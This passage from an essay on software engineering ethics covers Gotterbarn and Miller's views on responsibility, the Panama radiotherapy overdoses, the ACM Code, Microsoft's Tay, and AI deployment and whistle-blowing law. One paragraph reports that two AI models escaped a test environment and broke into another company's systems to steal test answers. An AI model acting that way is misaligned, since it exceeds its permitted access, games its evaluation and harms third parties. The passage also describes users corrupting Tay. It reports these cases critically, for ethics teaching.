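The second check looks the most useful here, because the accident began with an ordinary request from a doctor. But none of the four checks would have revealed that a crossed outline doubles the treatment time. Someone had to enter bad outlines and compare the results with a hand calculation to find that out. A team can use the checks to identify the part of a program that most needs such testing, although a good tester of radiotherapy software might not need that help.

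### How far an engineer's responsibility extends

All four checks are based on the assumption that engineers should look for harms nobody has asked them to consider. Gotterbarn (2001) defends this assumption in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility*, using John Ladd's distinction between negative and positive responsibility. Negative responsibility is about blame and liability, and people discuss it mainly to find out who is excused. Positive responsibility is a duty to consider how one's work affects others, whether or not one could be blamed or sued for it.

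Gotterbarn rejects the excuse that programming is ethically neutral, like solving a crossword puzzle. He describes a programmer whose software accurately moved an X-ray machine up and down a pole. A technician told a patient to get off the table and then sent the machine down to table height. The patient had not heard, and the machine crushed him. Gotterbarn argues that if the programmer had thought about the people around the machine, he might have made the software require the technician to confirm the last movement.

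The other excuse is that too many people contributed for any of them to be responsible. Gotterbarn imagines an accounting system that fails because clerks find its screens unusable. The consultant did not understand the task well enough, the manager did not involve the clerks, and the designer never looked at their paper forms. Each can blame the others. Gotterbarn argues that all three are responsible, to different degrees, and that finding one at fault does not excuse the rest. By the same reasoning, Multidata's developers would be responsible alongside the physicists.

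He asks still more of professionals. A plumber must take care that the work injures nobody, but need not advise customers about how it affects their quality of life. A computing professional owes a "higher degree of care", which includes trying to do good for the people the software affects.

James Stieb (2008) objected to nearly all of this in *A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, calling the ideal vague, counterproductive and impossible. He argues that it holds professionals responsible for an unspecified list of bad events and obliges them to satisfy social needs that nobody has the authority to define. He also thinks it confuses two meanings of "good" engineering, efficient and moral.

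Stieb criticized Gotterbarn for claiming, among other things, that a proper understanding of responsibility would prevent most or all computer disasters. In *Once More Unto the Breach* (2008), Gotterbarn denied holding this view, but his 2001 paper had given Stieb some excuse for reading him that way. In the abstract, he says only that positive responsibility will reduce many problems, but in the conclusion he calls it "clear" that the disasters described at the start of the paper would not have occurred. He offers no evidence for this stronger claim, though it covers only a handful of cases, such as a 1991 telephone outage that followed an untested change to three lines of code.

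Miller (2008) also replied, in *Critiquing a critique*, that Stieb's paper raised real issues even if Stieb had misread Gotterbarn. These included the right attitude to bugs and the meaning of the public good in computing. Chuck Huff, whose account of Therac-25 Gotterbarn and Miller cite in 2009, wrote a third reply. He argued that the misreading reflected the outlook of organisations devoted narrowly to financial success, and that an outlook centred on customers or quality could be shown to matter more. Stieb answered that the inflated reading persisted despite Gotterbarn's rejection of it, that it did not belong to any one type of organisation, and that nobody could show one outlook to be more important than the others.

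The dispute matters to the 2009 article because Gotterbarn and Miller cite Stieb when they "emphatically disagree" that a flight control problem is merely technical. They hardly need to win the dispute to make their point about Panama, because software that doubles a radiation dose without warning fails even the plumber's standard of not injuring people. Stieb could accept that conclusion while rejecting everything Gotterbarn adds to the standard.

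The Qantas case depends much more on positive responsibility. The engineers met the certification rules, so anyone who faults them ethically has to say what further care they owed, and Stieb's complaint about vagueness has some force there. Missing a pattern in the data is primarily an engineering mistake. It becomes a moral failing if the engineers were careless about the people at risk, which the ATSB's findings do not show.

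The article's wider claims also depend on positive responsibility. Gotterbarn and Miller write that true professionals are not "guns for hire" and must think beyond the specification. They extend the duty to cover welfare as well as safety, as in the child support case. Stieb's question about who defines social needs is hardest to answer for welfare, because members of the public want different things.

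### How avoidable the failures were

The mistake that caused an accident is easier to spot afterward than it was for the designers. Gotterbarn and Miller make little allowance for this, although they acknowledge that disasters attract more attention than good work. Disasters alone also cannot show how often equally careful teams built systems that never failed.

In Panama, outside auditors tested the planning system in February 1999 and again in February 2001, when patients were receiving overdoses. Each time, the measured dose was within about 2% of the intended one. Nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering blocks, so they tested only ordinary uses. The designers could hardly have predicted that shortcut.

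Multidata's programmers only had to expect that somebody would eventually enter an invalid outline, and make the program reject it. In June 2001 Multidata told customers that it did not have enough information to reproduce the problem. Seven weeks later it had identified the crossed outline as the cause and was testing a filter. Airbus's engineers, by contrast, had expected false data and built a defence against it, which failed only when the spikes in the data came at a particular interval.

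The most avoidable failure in Panama may have come after the design was finished. FDA examiners found that Multidata had received at least six complaints about calculation errors involving certain kinds of blocks but had not identified the underlying fault. Investigating the complaints would have taken no unusual foresight, but Borrás does not date them, so some may have arrived too late to help the patients in Panama.

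## Applying the reasoning to the deployment of AI systems

Gotterbarn and Miller's 2009 article does not discuss the deployment of AI. The programs it covers followed rules written by engineers, so a patient investigator could usually trace a failure to a missing check or a bad requirement. A machine learning system derives its behaviour from data, and often nobody can trace its failures this way. Both men turned to such systems later. Miller co-wrote a paper about a Microsoft chatbot, Gotterbarn gave a talk on using a code of ethics before anything goes wrong, and they worked together on the 2018 revision of the ACM Code.

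### The 2018 ACM Code

The previous version of the ACM's code of ethics dated from 1992. By the time the revision began, the ACM's ethics committee was getting many questions about AI, machine learning and robotics, according to *Making a Positive Impact*, the Communications of the ACM article that introduced the first draft. Gotterbarn chaired the task force, and Miller sat on its seven-member executive committee. In an interview for Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, Gotterbarn said the ACM wanted to keep up with fields such as AI and cybersecurity and was not reacting to particular scandals.

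The task force added a paramountcy clause and strengthened it between drafts. The public good was "a primary consideration" in the first draft and "the paramount consideration" in the text that the ACM (2018) adopted. Principle 1.1 also gives some guidance on conflicts between two parts of the public, which the Software Engineering Code leaves to judgement. In such conflicts, the needs of the less advantaged should get "increased attention and priority", though the principle does not specify how much.

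Principle 2.5 calls for extraordinary care in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must either reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use or not deploy it. The terms "extraordinary" and "frequent" are not defined, so a careless company could claim to comply. But the principle does rule out the common plan of releasing an unpredictable system and moving on to the next project. A team without the money or staff to keep checking such a system should not release it.

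Principle 3.7 concerns systems that become part of society's infrastructure, such as those used in health care, travel and government. Leaders must monitor how much society depends on these systems and make sure access to them is fair. Computing professionals have a duty to see that somebody develops a standard of care where no suitable one exists. The drafters had machine learning in mind, although the final wording does not mention it. Discussing a later draft in Communications of the ACM, they wrote that the principle "advocates deeper analysis of emergent systems such as machine learning".

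### What Microsoft should have expected of Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 so that it could learn human habits of speech by talking with people. Some users set out to corrupt it, and within 24 hours Microsoft shut it down for posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. The company told its critics that it had built filters, studied Tay with diverse groups of users and tested it under stress. It blamed the messages on a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

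In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that learning software, meaning any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, always has a vulnerability of this sort. Ordinary code stops changing when a company releases it, and some of the company's engineers understand it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Tay's developers had neither advantage, so their tests justified less confidence. Miller and colleagues write, "Ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse." The developers may not have foreseen this particular attack, but they should have expected Tay to do something they had not predicted.

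Gotterbarn and Miller want developers of software that learns to control what it first learns from, to be unusually open about what they do not know, and to test for longer and with more safeguards before releasing it to the public. They also want better regulation, including something like the boards that review university experiments on human subjects. They think close human monitoring would have kept all of Tay's offensive messages from the public, which presumably means checking each message before Tay posted it.

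The argument is convincing for Tay, partly because nobody needed Tay and delaying it would not have harmed the public. The case for caution also applies to today's language models, but it is weaker. Most of these models are not learning software in the strict sense, because their developers fix the parameters before release and conversations with users do not change them. But a fixed model can still surprise its developers, and they cannot reliably connect an error to its cause, which was half of the argument.

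### Proactive CARE

Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020), in *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, doubted that AI needed many ethics codes of its own. In their slides, they mock people who write such codes believing that "no one has ever thought of this before". They also mock "ethics theater", in which a company lists its values and hangs the list on the wall.

If Gogoll and colleagues are right that companies cherry-pick among the values in a code, more codes will give them more to pick from. That is a better argument against adding codes than the jokes, which are weak evidence. But the ACM Code contains only a few sentences that bear directly on machine learning, and most teams will need more detailed guidance from somewhere.

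Gotterbarn and Wolf preferred to apply the existing code with a procedure called Proactive CARE:

1. Consider who is affected, including people whose jobs or circumstances will change, and collect a range of plausible alternatives.
2. Analyze what the team owes these people, what rights they have, and which technical facts and principles of the ACM Code matter most.
3. Review the responsibilities and policies that bear on the decision, look for more creative alternatives, and return to the first two steps before going ahead.
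4. Evaluate the options, choose the best, state its trade-offs, and monitor the decision afterwards.

A booklet published with the 2018 code applied the same four steps to fictional cases, mostly with questions about decisions already made. The 2020 version is for use during a project, preferably by a team. Gotterbarn and Wolf think good people cause harm because they assume that only bad people do, and because they focus so narrowly on the technical problem that they overlook the people outside it. Colleagues with different knowledge may notice those people.

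Working as a team also changes what happens when someone objects. The slides contrast a "Moral Bailout," who quietly resigns or does the bad deed, with a "Moral Hero," who blows the whistle and leads the public outrage. Between these extremes, an engineer can show the company what it would gain by refusing, or ask whether it would get sued if somebody found out. Managers can make this easier by regularly asking staff what worries them about a system, in reviews that don't affect pay. Gotterbarn and Wolf call this internal whistle-blowing, and they think a team decision reduces the need for heroes.

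This is more practical advice than the radar engineer got in 2009. But Gotterbarn and Wolf offer no evidence that teams using CARE make better decisions, and in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, showing people the ACM Code made no measurable difference to their decisions. Everyone on a team can also overlook the same people.

### A constructed example: screening benefit claims

The following case is invented and is not from Gotterbarn or Miller. A government agency has hired a contractor to build an AI system that decides benefit claims. In a trial on 10,000 claims from a past year, the system wrongly refused 1% of the 9,000 claimants who were fluent in English and 6% of the 1,000 with limited English. In total, it wrongly refused 150 people, or 1.5%. The agency considers this excellent, because its caseworkers wrongly refuse about 2% of each group, and it wants to launch the system at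 once.

**Consider.** The average doesn't show how the system affects the people with the most to lose. Claimants with limited English make up a tenth of all claimants but receive 60 of the 150 wrong refusals. The team also considers the caseworkers, whose jobs will change, and lists the alternatives to a full launch.

**Analyze.** The agency is right that keeping the caseworkers would mean 200 wrong refusals a year instead of 150. But a full launch would triple the number among people with limited English, from 20 to 60. Principle 1.1 gives their needs priority, and principle 1.4 forbids discrimination and requires a way to appeal. Because the trial revealed the 6% rate, these refusals are now foreseeable.

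**Review.** The team looks for an alternative and finds that the system could decide only the claims it handles well:

| Wrong refusals a year | Caseworkers decide all claims | System decides all claims | System decides for fluent speakers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English (9,000) | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Limited English (1,000) | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 110 |

The split is better than a full launch for people with limited English and better than no launch for everyone else. But when the team goes back to the first step, it finds that the agency can't identify everyone with limited English. The agency can ask claimants which language they prefer, but some will look fluent because a relative filled in the form. The team therefore decides that the system may approve a claim by itself, but a caseworker must decide the claim afresh before any refusal takes effect. The agency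 also gives caseworkers some claims that the system approved, so that they don't learn to assume that every claim they see should be refused.

In the evaluation step, the team recommends the split launch, with refusal letters that explain in the claimant's own language how to appeal. The main trade-off is that people with limited English will wait longer than everyone else, which also disadvantages them. To shorten that wait, the agency should spend some of the time it saves on their claims.

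Monitoring needs care because wrongly refused people may not complain, as the child support system showed. The team runs the system in the background on 200 claims from people with limited English, where it would expect about 12 errors at the old rate of 6% and two at the rate for fluent speakers. Rechecking 200 claims at random would not help much, because only about 20 would come from this group, and the team would expect to find roughly one wrong refusal among them at the old rate. The team and the agency also agree in advance at what error rate they will switch the system off and who can do it.

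If the agency insists on a full launch anyway, the engineers should refuse to approve it and take the table to their own executives and the agency's senior officials. If that fails, they can go to the public auditor or an ombudsman. Principle 1.7 permits them to disclose evidence that someone is violating the code, but only to appropriate authorities. They would not need to reveal any claimant's file.

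### Where AI strains the reasoning

Unlike the benefits system, which has one client and one purpose, a general-purpose model may draft a contract for one user and give medical advice to the next, and its developer will never meet most of the people affected. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, point out that professions have duties of their own. For example, a lawyer takes the client's side, and a doctor may ask questions that would be rude from anyone else. Most work on AI ethics assumes a single set of general values, yet the same model now does the work of many professions, often for people who would not have hired a professional.

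Asscher and Musolesi describe a widespread view that professional duties are subordinate to general ethics, much as the Software Engineering Code puts the public interest above loyalty to a client. This ranking still makes sense for a general-purpose model. But the first step of the method is to work out whom the software affects, and a developer who doesn't know what people will use the model for can't say definitely. The business that puts the model to a particular use can answer this better.

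The contractor in the example could measure the 6% error rate, but if it had built the system on another company's model, it might not know the cause or be able to retrain the model. The model's developer could retrain it but would never see the refused claims. In earlier work that they quote, Miller and colleagues hold that developers, buyers, trainers and deployers all share responsibility, and that not knowing how a system will behave is a shared failing. This rules out a developer's blanket advice to check every output, which resembles Multidata's disclaimer, but it does not settle who must act first. A sensible rule would require whoever discovers a harm to tell those who can fix it, and anyone who can stop the system to do so in the meantime.

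Learned behaviour also makes it harder to reach a well-founded belief that a system is safe. Suppose 30 of the claimants in the trial spoke the same rare language and the system decided all 30 claims correctly. Its true error rate for that language could still be nearly 10%, since a system with that error rate would have about a one in twenty chance of deciding 30 claims without a mistake. With ordinary software, an engineer could read the code to see whether the language made any difference, but there is no such easy check for a learned model.

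Testing an AI system can itself be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) describes the incident in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Miller and colleagues had recommended testing learning software thoroughly in a controlled environment before the public has any contact with it. For models this capable, engineers need good evidence of safety before testing starts, as well as before release.

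The most serious difficulty with placing the burden of proof on those who want to deploy a system is that delay can also harm people. In the fighter case, Gotterbarn and Miller reasonably put the burden on whoever wants to fly, because a plane on the ground endangers nobody. But the benefits agency already wrongly refuses 200 people each year, and if the engineers demand near-certainty before launching anything, some people will be wrongly refused when an earlier launch would have prevented it. It is fairer to ask whether such a system is safer than what it would replace, for each group it affects. This argument does not support releasing something merely new, as Microsoft did with Tay.

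### When AI agents write the software

AI agents now write much software, which makes ethical decisions easier to miss. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, note that an agent adding a feature may also decide how long to keep users' data, or whether a screen works for blind users. A developer may then approve the change without anyone having made those choices deliberately. In 2010, Gotterbarn and Miller advised looking for human values in technical decisions, but they assumed that an engineer was making those decisions. Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams list the choices an agent must refer to a human, keep its changes small enough to review, and record who approved what.

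Developers can also write ethical instructions for agents in configuration files. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 such files from public software projects and found statements matching a recognised ethical principle in 39.4% of them. Many of these statements cover ordinary good practice, such as keeping passwords out of the code. In a sample the researchers read closely, 57% of the statements named developers, maintainers or other contributors, while only 20% named end users or society.

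The 93 files on fairness in the sample covered matters such as translation and access for people with disabilities, but none dealt with discrimination. An agent following them might translate a benefits form well but never compare error rates between groups. Many of the projects probably make no decisions about people, which weakens this as evidence of neglect. Of 95 files on accountability, 57 required a human to approve the agent's actions, but only 15 required anyone to review its output. Gao and colleagues warn that quick approval may give only a feeling of control. They did not test whether agents follow the instructions.

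### Going outside an AI company

For some AI engineers, the last step of the method is less risky now than it was in 2009. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or use a contract to stop them from reporting.

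The full text is available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have power over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, an employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

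These rules suit a report to a government inspector, the route that seemed best for the radar engineer, but they do not protect a disclosure to the press. They also cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer with a different job who notices a hazard gets no special protection from SB 53, though Loui and Miller would still expect that engineer to give a warning.

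The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model. Sixty wrongly refused benefit claims fall far below that threshold. An older California law protects employees more widely, but only if they have reason to think they are disclosing something illegal. An engineer who reports a harm that is legal and less than catastrophic therefore has little protection under either law, although clause 1.04 of the Software Engineering Code may still require the report.

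In July 2026, AI company employees also published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Nolan reported that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

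There is no sign that SB 53 or the letter drew on Gotterbarn and Miller's work. The letter was not whistle-blowing in the usual sense, since it revealed no secrets and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it by the next day. Signing it probably took less courage than Carpenter needed at Sandia.

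The letter addresses a problem that Gotterbarn and Miller left open in the case of the toy company's database, where a less scrupulous consultant could replace the one who refused. Experts told Nolan that AI companies face the same difficulty, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. With common rules and a way to check that everyone follows them, restraint could protect the public instead of just moving the work elsewhere. Until such rules exist, an engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release still has to take that concern to colleagues, managers and, if necessary, the authorities.
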